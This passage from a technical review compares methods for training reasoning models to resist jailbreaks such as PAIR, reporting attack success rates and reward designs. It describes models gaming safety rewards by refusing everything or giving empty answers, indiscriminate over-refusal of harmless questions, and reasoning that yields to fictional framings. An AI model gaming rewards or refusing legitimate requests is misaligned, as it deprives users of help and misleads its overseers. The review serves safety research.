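The reasoning models needed training examples that included reasoning, while the instruct models did slightly better without it. Training seems to work best when the examples match how the model normally responds. Bare refusals don't teach a reasoning model how to reason about a harmful request, so if it starts to reason as usual, it can fall back into the habits that Yong and Bach describe.

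The reasoning may not have to be long. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of training data on Qwen3-14B and the distilled models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 known jailbreak templates to get 4,000 prompts. For each kind of data, they kept 1,000 responses that the safety classifier ReasoningShield had judged safe in both reasoning and answer, and added 100 harmless questions.

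The six kinds differ in how the model deals with the harmful prompts:

| Training data | How the reasoning was produced | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Default | DeepSeek-R1 responds as usual | 566 |
| RealSafe | DeepSeek-R1 follows the RealSafe-R1 instruction | 435 |
| Improved | DeepSeek-R1 follows a stricter instruction | 397 |
| Short | GPT-4o reasons briefly about safety | 155 |
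| Template | GPT-4o checks eight harm categories in turn | 176 |
| None | An empty chain of thought and a stock refusal | 17 |

They tested each model on 50 harmful questions from AdvBench in three ways: as written, reworded by an automated method that uses persuasive arguments, and under PAIR with up to three attempts. Llama-Guard judged the answers. Averaging over the four models gives these attack success rates:

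| Training data | Direct questions | Persuasion | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.5% | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| Default | 10.5% | 49.0% | 63.0% |
| RealSafe | 1.5% | 7.0% | 26.0% |
| Improved | 1.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% |
| Short | 3.5% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Template | 5.0% | 0.5% | 7.0% |
| None | 30.0% | 26.0% | 38.5% |

Under PAIR, training on the improved data reduced the rate from 76% in the untrained models to 13%. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the fall from 63% to 13%, which compares the improved data with default distillation.

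With 50 questions per model, each answer changes a model's rate by two percentage points. Of 200 attacks, 26 succeeded against models trained on the improved data, 27 with the short data and 14 with the template data, and differences of that size could easily be chance. The improvement over RealSafe data is more convincing, since the attack success rate fell on all four models. All the training prompts used jailbreak templates, so the models had been trained on many disguised requests, though none from PAIR.

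Short reasoning is probably enough because deciding whether a request is harmful rarely takes many steps. Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning in short and long examples followed much the same steps: analysing the request, comparing it with a policy, and deciding on a response. The longer examples added speculation about the user's motives, such as whether the user was merely curious, but this almost never changed the decision.

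The data with no reasoning gave erratic results. Under PAIR, the rate was 2% for Qwen3-14B but 64% for the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which was hardly better than before training. When these models failed, they tended to reason at length instead of leaving the chain of thought empty, and then answer. This fits the STAR-1 result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other kinds of data left reasoning largely intact, although scores on some individual tests fell by more than the averages did.

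### Reasoning that refuses but hesitates

Default distillation did poorly even though a classifier had checked every example. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues examined the reasoning and identified five risky patterns:

- **No safety awareness:** the reasoning never recognises that the request is harmful.
- **Strong vacillation:** it recognises the harm but considers giving the harmful help anyway.
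- **Weak vacillation:** it rejects the harmful part but considers going along with the framing, such as a persona or story.
- **Harmful additions:** it includes details that would help someone do harm.
- **Inconsistency:** the answer contradicts the conclusion of the reasoning.

In an example of weak vacillation, the model decides not to explain how to make a bomb but still plans to write the detective scene in which the user wanted the explanation. Nothing in this text is harmful, so the classifier does not filter it out. Filtering made most of the other patterns much less common, but the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%.

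Zhang and colleagues then trained the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on sets of 250 examples. Removing every risky pattern except weak vacillation did not improve on the filtered baseline, whose attack success rate was 45%. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered the rate to 21%. Many jailbreaks place a harmful request in a fictional or professional setting, and a model that has learned to respect the setting is more likely to comply.

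This is a problem for any method that relies on a harm classifier, because examples that are harmless in themselves can still teach a harmful habit. Stricter filtering for all five patterns would leave only 6.6% of the distilled responses. Zhang and colleagues instead produced the improved data by changing the instruction to DeepSeek-R1. The new instruction required the model to refuse as soon as it found a violation, even in a fictional or hypothetical framing, to include no harmful details, and to begin its answer with "Sorry" if its reasoning called for refusal.

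Further tests on the 7-billion-parameter model varied the training recipe. A thousand safety examples worked much better than a hundred. Leaving out the 100 harmless questions cut attack success to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but raised over-refusal to as much as 54.7%. The overall pattern held when a different model wrote the examples. Average attack success was 38.0% for default data and 6.7% for improved data with DeepSeek-R1, and 30.0% and 14.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

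The best learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, was 5 × 10⁻⁶. Higher rates made the model less safe and worse at reasoning.

Finally, they ran the same tests on STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1. PAIR succeeded against the 7- and 32-billion-parameter STAR-1 models 42% and 46% of the time, although neither model gave a harmful answer to any direct question. PAIR's success rates were 8% and 12% for RealSafe-R1, and 12% and 8% for the models trained on the improved data. The improved data matched RealSafe-R1 with 1,000 safety examples instead of 15,000. RealSafe-R1 and the improved data both include many jailbreak prompts, which may explain much of their advantage over STAR-1.

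### Building a check into the reasoning

If reasoning models notice harm and answer anyway, training could teach them to judge harm at a fixed point in the chain of thought and base the next step on that judgment. AltTrain, a method from In and colleagues, does this. They argue that reasoning models answer harmful requests because their training teaches them to understand the problem and then solve it. AltTrain adds an assessment of harm between these two steps.

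For a harmful request, the training example contains three short parts. The first is the opening sentence of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which usually restates the request. The second is GPT-4o's assessment, which begins "I think this instruction is harmful because" and gives a reason. The third is a fixed sentence saying that no further consideration is necessary. For a harmless request, the assessment states that the request is harmless, and DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning and answer follow. In and colleagues took about 900 harmful and 100 harmless prompts at random from SafeChain.

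The evaluation covered two sets of direct harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. Across the five distilled models, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 70–84% to 4–14%. Changes in reasoning scores ranged from −3.1 to +2.0 points. When an attacker approached the harmful goal gradually over several messages, the rate fell from 52.5% to 15%, compared with 22.5% for STAR-1.

These harm rates are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who used Llama-Guard, because In and colleagues had several language models vote on whether an answer complied. On WildJailbreak, In and colleagues counted 91.6% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's answers as harmful, while Wang and colleagues counted 50%.

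The assessment appears to matter. Without it, harmful answers rose from 14.3% to 31.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.8% to 15.6% for the 8-billion-parameter one. There is less evidence that the opening step helps. Leaving it out made both models safer, and it lowered the larger model's reasoning score by 3.5 points but raised the smaller model's by a point.

Another of their tests undermines the claim that structure is the root cause. When 500 of the 1,000 examples were harmless, instead of 100, the same structure left the rates of harmful answers at 73.4% and 73.8%, about as high as with 1,000 ordinary SafeChain examples (71.3% and 76.5%). SafeChain's weakness may therefore come as much from its mix of prompts as from its reasoning. The harmless examples are also much longer than the refusals and may have outweighed them during training.

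*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called *Answer-Then-Check*, in which the model summarises its intended answer in one to five sentences, compares the summary with safety policies, and then answers or declines. The check comes after the summary because a disguised request can look innocent, but trying to answer it often reveals what the user is really asking for.

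To make the training data, Cao and colleagues needed harmful answers, which most models refuse to write. They used Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed refusals from its training data. Other models summarised the answers and wrote the safety checks. The dataset, ReSA, has 80,426 examples. More than half are harmless, including 29,072 prompts in the style of jailbreaks.

Cao and colleagues trained two ordinary instruct models, so their results may not carry over directly to reasoning models. They tested the models on StrongREJECT requests, both as written and under seven kinds of attack.

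| Model and training | Average safety rate | Safety rate under PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 50.1% | 26.2% |
| Llama 8B, WildJailbreak answers | 71.7% | 32.9% |
| Llama 8B, ReSA | 90.5% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 7B, before | 31.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak answers | 64.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 7B, ReSA | 89.5% | 71.9% |

ReSA includes prompts made with PAIR and two other attacks, so part of the gain could come from training on those attacks. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained a version on 63,000 examples drawn only from WildJailbreak. It still resisted several kinds of attack better than a model trained on all 262,000 ordinary answers in WildJailbreak, which is fairly strong evidence that the check itself helps. Training on a random 500 examples also worked about as well as training on the full set, at least for Qwen in the four conditions they tried.

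The two models lost an average of 2.1 and 2.5 points across mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Qwen also took about a third longer to answer mathematics problems, but Cao and colleagues removed nearly all of this delay by adding 1,000 ordinary examples that trained the model to skip the check on everyday questions. On questions about self-harm, two judge models rated the method's supportive answers above plain refusals in 88% to 95% of comparisons.

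The drawback is that the model summarizes the harmful answer in its chain of thought, which anyone running an open model can read. Cao and colleagues report that adding reinforcement learning makes these summaries safe too.

### Safety data in the model's own words

Training on examples from DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o may teach a model to refuse but also pull it away from the style in which it reasons best. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspect that this mismatch causes much of the safety tax. They have the target model rewrite each chain of thought and answer in its own words before training on them. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, they keep the original text.

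They tested this on s1.1-7B with the datasets DirectRefusal, STAR-1, and R1-Act (an earlier structured dataset from In and colleagues). Before safety training, the model had a safety rate of 38.3% and a reasoning score of 57.8%.

| Dataset | Safety rate: original | Safety rate: rewritten | Reasoning: original | Reasoning: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 96.3% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
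| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-Act | 98.4% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

Rewriting helped in every case, including for s1.1-32B, whose reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 60.1% after fine-tuning on the rewritten DirectRefusal, compared with 47.0% after fine-tuning on the original. But the gain was large only for the two datasets of short, formulaic reasoning. It was 3.4 points for STAR-1, which already contains varied chains of thought. Removing a repeated formula may therefore matter more than matching the model's style.

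The original datasets also reduced capability far more here than in other studies. Wang and colleagues saw a 3-point loss from STAR-1 at the same size, and In and colleagues found almost no loss when they trained two s1 models on structured data. One likely reason is that Xie and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the value that Zhang and colleagues found best. They also cut off outputs at 5,000 tokens, which penalises models that reason at length. The benefit of rewriting might be much smaller at a lower learning rate.

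Xie and colleagues also trained models on just 10 examples from each dataset, and these models still reached safety rates of 88% to 98%. They take this as a sign that training activates knowledge the model already has. They may be right, but the models also failed to answer 48% to 70% of harmless XSTest questions, so some of the apparent safety comes from indiscriminate refusal.

In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues had the model write its own training responses from scratch, using prompts from SafeChain. A frozen copy of the model answers both harmful and harmless prompts. For the harmful ones, the researchers add an instruction telling it that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. Llama-Guard removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction.

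The argument for this rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Kini and colleagues used to measure drift. Let p be the model's own distribution of responses to a prompt, α the probability that a response passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of its responses that pass. For any source r of safe examples:

KL(r, p) = −log α + KL(r, p⁺)

The first term is the minimum change needed to make the model safe. The second is zero only if the examples have the same distribution as the model's own safe responses. Suppose a model complies 80% of the time, refuses in one wording 15% of the time, and refuses in another 5% of the time. Then α is 0.2 and the first term is about 1.61. If the teacher always used the rarer wording, the second term would be about 1.39.

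ThinkSafe does not quite reach this minimum for harmful prompts, because the added instruction changes which refusals the model tends to write. The formula also describes only the training examples. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence does not guarantee better performance after training, so its effect on performance has to be tested.

| Model | WildJailbreak, harmful answers: before | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Reasoning: before | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
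|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | 35.2% | 7.5% | 74.5% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 29.3% | 7.4% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Distilled 7B | 53.2% | 48.8% | 35.4% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| Distilled 8B | 49.7% | 17.6% | 21.2% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 67.6% |

ThinkSafe worked very well on the four Qwen3 models and preserved reasoning in all of them. The distilled models improved less, probably because a model can write good refusals for its own training only if it has kept the ability to refuse. The instruction is also essential. When Lee and colleagues sampled from Qwen3-8B without it and applied SafeChain's five-response rule, training did not make the model safer.

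They also had two models of similar size write training data for each other. Data from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the reasoning score of Qwen3-1.7B by 22.6 points. This result supports the idea that a mismatch between models can itself harm reasoning, because the examples were neither short nor formulaic refusals from an outside template.

### Changing fewer parameters

Lee and colleagues trained all their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of parameters W, the corrected version is:

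W + s × B × A

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and s is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, which Lee and colleagues used, B and A together have about 262,000 entries, or 1.6% as many. A smaller correction should have less scope to disturb the model's other skills.

It may also be less able to teach refusal. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 47.9% of StrongREJECT requests after STAR-1 training. Wang and colleagues, who updated all the parameters, reduced the rate to 1.0%. Before STAR-1 training, the rate was almost the same in both studies (63.6% and 63.9%), so the difference most likely comes from how the model was trained. ThinkSafe's lead over STAR-1 on this model may partly reflect the weak effect of STAR-1 training in Lee and colleagues' tests.

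Xie and colleagues report a more striking result with a memory-saving form of LoRA on s1.1-7B. After training on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model had a safety rate of 98.7% and a reasoning score of 59.2%, slightly higher than before training, so there was no safety tax. But when trained on the original data, the model scored exactly the same as before training on five of eight tests, including one with 12,032 questions. Either that training run had almost no effect or the paper's table contains an error. A fairer comparison would train both models until they refused equally often, then measure their reasoning.

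## What does reinforcement learning add?

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate safe reasoning that someone has written and checked. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses instead, so the model can learn safe reasoning that appears in no example. But the model can also learn shortcuts that score well, such as refusing everything. Much of the research on this approach is about designing rewards that prevent these shortcuts.

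### Rewarding a model for following written policies

The best-known method is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) and used to train its o-series models. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives a model safety-related prompts and the relevant parts of OpenAI's written policies, so that the chains of thought refer to those policies. A reward model with access to the policies filters the responses. OpenAI then deletes the policies from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, as Wang and colleagues later did for STAR-1. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores the responses.

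Earlier methods used written rules only to label example answers as good or bad, so the model had to infer the rules from the examples. After deliberative alignment, o1 could work through a policy in its chain of thought. In OpenAI's published example, a user encoded a request for help hiding payments from the police. The model decoded the request, recognised the trick, compared the request with the policy on illegal behaviour and refused.

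OpenAI reported that o1 did much better than GPT-4o on its safety tests. Compared with GPT-4o and other leading models, o1 resisted more of the jailbreaks built on StrongREJECT and refused fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest. This early result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o1 differed from those models in far more than its safety training.

OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reason. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse, and this decision depended too much on the apparent intent of the user. When they asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material in two wordings, o3 answered one in full and refused the other. The new reward ignores the refusal decision and scores the final answer on two scales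 from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed harmful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the problem and suggests a safe alternative might also score 1 for safety but 0.6 for helpfulness, so its reward of 0.6 would be the highest of the three.

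Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new reward made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same on other prompts. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than a point on a scale of 1 to 4. Part of that rise comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score.

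### What deliberative alignment leaves unsafe

OpenAI has not released the weights of its o-series models, so outside researchers have studied open versions of the method. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers and six instruct models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters as students. The teachers wrote policy-based reasoning for the roughly 41,000 requests that Wang and colleagues had collected for STAR-1. Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the students on this reasoning, then trained them with reinforcement learning.

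A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. However, the 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its general performance when it learned from a weak teacher, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The students also refused inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In a large share of the cases where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. This is better than consistent compliance, but it gives limited protection against a user who keeps trying. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries five times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting at least one harmful answer.

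To find the source of the unsafe answers, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the instruct model it was trained from. The two models' token probabilities and final-token activations were closer on unsafe responses. They conclude that the students retain unsafe behaviour from the original model. They used this finding to build a defence that samples eight responses and keeps the one whose activations are least like the original model's.

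| Test | Fall in attack success after fine-tuning | Fall after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (jailbreaks collected online) | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 31.3% | 35.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 35.4% | 48.0% |

These are average relative reductions. The right-hand column matters most here because it shows that some harmful answers remained after reinforcement learning, and that the filter removed a third or half of them. Choosing a response at random made almost no difference, so the activations carry information about safety.

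The attribution to the original model is less certain. A student's safe responses usually follow the new policy-based style, which the original model never used, so distance from the original may partly measure how well a response follows that style. The selection rule also lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by 7.6% on grade-school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal" loss that Pathmanathan and Huang describe. The same version of Llama-Guard filtered the training data, supplied the reward and judged the results, so any consistent error in its judgments would affect all three.

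### How a model can game a safety reward

A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, but a harmful request has countless harmless responses, many of them useless. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, ran into this problem while developing TARS, a training recipe for the instruct model Qwen2.5-1.5B. An automated moderation service rates each answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm, and the safety reward depends on the highest rating:

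safety reward = 1 if the highest rating is below 0.1, and 1 − the highest rating otherwise

If a user asks how to make a petrol bomb, an apology, a blank response and the remark "Cocktails are sweet" all earn the full reward. When Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became very short and the model also began to refuse harmless requests. The advantage formula that DeepSeek used helps to explain why the model didn't recover. Once every response to a prompt scores 1, each score equals the group average and every advantage is zero, so training no longer favours careful reasoning over a stock apology.

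Their solution was to mix in ordinary requests and harmless requests that look harmful, and to score these with a separate reward model for helpfulness. A second factor, 1 or 0, checks that the response has a properly marked chain of thought:

total reward = format × (safety for harmful prompts, or helpfulness for harmless ones)

Suppose that half of the prompts are harmful, and that a refusal scores 1 if the request is harmful and 0.1 if it is harmless. A model that refuses everything averages 0.55. A model that refuses only the harmful requests and scores 0.8 on the others averages 0.9, so distinguishing the two kinds of request earns a higher score.

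TARS also needs a short fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues used a low learning rate and few passes to train the model on about 3,600 responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote to 1,000 harmful prompts. They did not require these responses to be perfectly safe. They wanted to teach the model to explore a request at length, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses the model writes. Heavier fine-tuning would have made the model's responses too similar to one another.

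Kim and colleagues compared TARS with further supervised fine-tuning, using the same starting model, the same prompts and a similar amount of computing. They report that TARS better balanced resisting attacks on HarmBench with answering the harmless questions in XSTest. The TARS-trained models also wrote more when a request was ambiguous. This is among the cleaner evidence that reinforcement learning itself helps, but it comes from a single small model that did not already reason at length, so it doesn't show whether the training would preserve that ability.

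### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Much of the danger in a chain of thought comes from how it begins. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, measured this by giving DeepSeek's distilled models the first 200 words of another model's reasoning and letting them continue. The table shows safety rates on StrongREJECT, as judged by GPT-4o.

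| Distilled model | Own reasoning | Start written by the 1.5B model | Start written by the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Llama 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |

The 32-billion-parameter model lost half of its safety rate when it continued from the smallest model's reasoning. On average, the other models' safety rates fell by 21 percentage points after the unsafe start and rose by 20 after the safer one. Peng and colleagues summarise these changes as a 36.4% fall and a 91.7% rise, which makes good starts appear to help far more than bad starts hurt. But these figures are averages of relative changes, and the smallest model's rise from 14.0% to 51.1% dominates the second.

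In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model begins every chain of thought itself, so it gets little practice at recovering from bad reasoning. Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, provides that practice. For some of the harmful training prompts, they insert the opening of an unsafe chain of thought from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. For some harmless prompts, they insert an opening that leans towards refusal, written by the same model after fine-tuning on STAR-1. The reward depends on the prompt and the final answer, so the model does well only if it abandons the reasoning it was given.

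RECAP trains the model only on the tokens it writes after the inserted text, so the model is never rewarded for the bad opening, even when it recovers and gives a good answer. Mao and colleagues excluded the faulty reasoning from Safety Backtrack's training objective for a similar reason. But Safety Backtrack gives the model a written correction to imitate, while RECAP makes it recover without one.

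The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which never received an inserted opening. Peng and colleagues trained the distilled 8- and 14-billion-parameter models and compared them with versions trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. RECAP improved average safety scores by 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and helpfulness on harmless requests by 7.8%. The jailbreak tests contained no inserted reasoning, so the benefit extended beyond the situation used in training.

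Mathematics scores held up too. The training set included problems from the same collections as two of the three mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, so we can't conclude that safety training alone leaves reasoning intact. But the inserted openings did no visible harm, since the models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning saw the same problems and scored no better.

### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

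TARS and RECAP reward the final answer, so a model can set out harmful details in its chain of thought, refuse, and still earn full marks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, address this by splitting the reward for a harmful prompt into four parts, each between 0 and 1:

total reward = safe reasoning + no harmful content + consistency + usefulness

The reward has four equally weighted parts. The first, safe reasoning, rewards a chain of thought that identifies what is dangerous about the request without exploring how to do it. The second penalises harmful content. The third, consistency, requires the answer to follow from the reasoning, so if the reasoning concludes that the model should refuse, the answer must be a refusal. The fourth, usefulness, rewards safe advice alongside the refusal. Heavily favouring one part made training less stable.

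GPT-4o assigns the scores using guidelines that another language model writes for each prompt, such as a list of the risks that good reasoning should mention. The guidelines reduced GPT-4o's average error against human scores from 0.16 to 0.10. In a separate check, GPT-4o agreed with people on 90% to 94% of judgments, depending on the part.

The grading instructions blur the division somewhat. The harmful-content criterion covers only the answer, and half of its marks are for usefulness. Half of the marks for safe reasoning depend on keeping the chain of thought harmless. The total score can still separate responses that an answer-only reward treats as equal. Suppose two responses end in the same helpful refusal, but one includes harmful details in its reasoning. If it loses only half a mark, for safe reasoning, the totals are 3.5 and 4, and training favours the response without those details.

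A comparison on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model suggests that reinforcement learning mainly improves what the reward measures. Sun and colleagues trained one version with the same reinforcement learning algorithm but used a single safety score as the reward. On WildJailbreak, 99.2% of its answers were safe, compared with 89.6% after fine-tuning on STAR-1. But on Beyond Safe Answers, which checks whether the chain of thought identifies the real risk, it succeeded only 27.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for STAR-1 and over 70% for the version trained with the four-part reward.

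### Choosing what to train on

Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues briefly fine-tune the model on 100 examples from STAR-1 to give it some initial safety reasoning to improve. They report that this warm-up raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's safety rate on StrongREJECT from 32.9% to 89.5%. But they also report using one pass in batches of 128, which amounts to a single parameter update, with a learning rate of only 10⁻⁶. An update that small could hardly have produced such a large gain, so at least one of the reported settings is probably wrong.

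They then choose prompts of moderate difficulty. If all of a model's responses to a prompt are good, or all are bad, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. Sun and colleagues have the warmed-up model answer each prompt several times and define difficulty d as one minus the average reward. They discard the easiest tenth of the prompts and sample the rest with a weight that is highest at the average difficulty m:

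weight = exp( −(d − m)² ÷ (2s²) )

Here s is the standard deviation of difficulty. If m is 0.5 and s is 0.2, a prompt with difficulty 0.5 has a weight of 1, one with difficulty 0.7 has a weight of 0.61, and one with difficulty 0.9 has a weight of 0.14, so hard prompts are rarer but still appear.

Training stabilized on prompts chosen this way but never on randomly chosen ones. That is a large effect for a fairly mild selection rule, and it may depend on the particular random prompts used.

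The model trains on harmful prompts together with reasoning problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, with answers that a program or another model can check. This avoids a safety stage made up only of harmful questions and refusals, like the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Sun and colleagues can also add harmless requests that look harmful, with their own rewards, to limit over-refusal.

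### Removing the part of an update that harms reasoning

Mixing the data doesn't stop a safety update from damaging reasoning, so Sun and colleagues also correct the update itself. A gradient lists how quickly a loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Let g be the gradient of the safety loss, r the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the learning rate. For a small step, the safety update changes the reasoning loss by approximately:

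change in reasoning loss ≈ −η (g · r)

The inner product g · r is the sum of the products of matching entries. If it is positive or zero, the safety update lowers the reasoning loss or leaves it unchanged. If it is negative, the update raises the reasoning loss, and this increase is, to a first approximation, the safety tax of that step.

The aim is therefore to find the gradient h that is closest to g while keeping h · r at zero or above. When g · r is already at least zero, h is simply g. When it is negative, the shortest correction is to add just enough of r, because a change at right angles to r would have no effect on the inner product. So h = g + λr for some number λ, and setting h · r to zero gives:

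(g · r) + λ(r · r) = 0, so λ = −(g · r) ÷ (r · r)

h = g − [(g · r) ÷ (r · r)] r

Suppose a model has two parameters, a safety gradient of (1, −1) and a reasoning gradient r of (0, 1). The gradients conflict because their inner product, 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1, is negative. Since r · r is 1, the corrected gradient is (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0). The correction removes the movement in the second parameter, which harmed reasoning, and keeps the movement in the first.

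In this example, this protection roughly halves the reduction in safety loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original update would have lowered the loss by about 0.1 × (g · g) = 0.2, while the corrected one lowers it by about 0.1 × (g · h) = 0.1.

To reduce this loss, Sun and colleagues look at a larger pool of reasoning problems at each step and keep those whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. They calculate r from these problems. The final update combines h with a multiple of r, so the model keeps training on reasoning, although the printed pseudocode leaves out the reasoning term.

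Sun and colleagues write that the projection is "effectively eliminating the safety tax", but the guarantee holds only to first order. A gradient describes the slope at the current parameters, and the slope can change during a step. Call the two parameters in the example x and y, both starting at zero, and suppose that the reasoning loss is y + 5x². Its gradient there is (0, 1), as before. The corrected safety update moves x to −0.1 and leaves y alone, yet the reasoning loss rises by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Halving the learning rate would cut the rise to about 0.0125. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss from this effect:

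safety tax ≤ (L ÷ 2) × sum over all steps of η² × (length of the update)²

L measures how sharply the reasoning gradient can change. The limit shrinks quickly as the learning rate is lowered, but it grows with every step, and calculating it requires an estimate of L.

The guarantee also applies only to the reasoning data used to calculate r. It doesn't protect skills that those problems don't exercise, or the problems that the selection step leaves out, which are the ones that safety training harms most. Suppose that one of these has a gradient of (−1, 1). Its inner product with the original safety gradient is −2, so it conflicts more than the problem in the example, and the selection step drops it first. Its inner product with the corrected gradient (1, 0) is still −1, so the update makes the model worse at it. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas common optimisers such as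 AdamW rescale the step for each parameter.

### What each part of SAVeR² contributes

Sun and colleagues removed one component at a time from the version they trained on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | StrongREJECT: safe | WildJailbreak: safe | Beyond Safe Answers | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6% | 98.4% | 78.0 | 93.1% | 33.7% |
| No safe-reasoning reward | 93.7% | 89.6% | 52.1 | 92.2% | 34.9% |
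| No harmful-content reward | 78.2% | 66.4% | 46.1 | 90.6% | 34.3% |
| No consistency reward | 92.8% | 93.2% | 47.9 | 91.8% | 30.1% |
| No mixed data | 98.3% | 99.2% | 61.9 | 90.6% | 30.1% |
| No gradient projection | 98.9% | 97.2% | 68.7 | 90.6% | 32.5% |

The Beyond Safe Answers score combines the safety of the answer with whether the reasoning identified the risk. Removing any of the three rewards lowered this score by at least 25 points, and removing the harmful-content reward also made many more answers unsafe. These effects are large and support scoring reasoning separately. The table has no version without the usefulness reward.

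The evidence for the gradient projection is much weaker. Without it, the model solved about 12 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and two fewer of the 166 in LiveCodeBench, which could be chance. The largest change was a 9-point drop on Beyond Safe Answers, which the theory doesn't predict, since the projection can only shorten the safety gradient. Either the selection of reasoning problems has some other benefit or scores vary this much between training runs. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would help show which explanation is right.

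Another experiment tested whether the model was merely copying its grader. Sun and colleagues replaced the GPT-4o grader with Qwen2.5-7B, which gave safe answers to only 72.5% of the harmful prompts when responding itself. The model trained on its scores reached 97.5%. Grading a response with a list of risks is easier than responding to a disguised request, so a fairly weak grader can still train a safer model.

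### Rewarding safe activations

*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, a method that rewards a model based on its internal activations at the last token of the chain of thought. Luo and colleagues collected examples of safe reasoning, unsafe reasoning and an intermediate kind that calls for reconsideration. They trained a small network to convert the activations into points, with each kind clustered around its own centre. A second small network estimates from a point how likely the reasoning is to be safe.

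During reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for activations that lie near the safe centre and far from the unsafe one. A judge also estimates the probability p that the written answer is safe, and the second network gives its own estimate q from the activations. These supply two more rewards:

answer reward = 2p − 1

consistency reward = 1 − |q − p|

If the judge rates a refusal 0.95 for safety but the estimate from the activations is only 0.30, the answer reward is 0.90 and the consistency reward is 0.35. If both estimates are 0.95, the consistency reward rises to 1. A harmful answer with matching unsafe activations also gets a high consistency reward, but its answer reward is close to −1.

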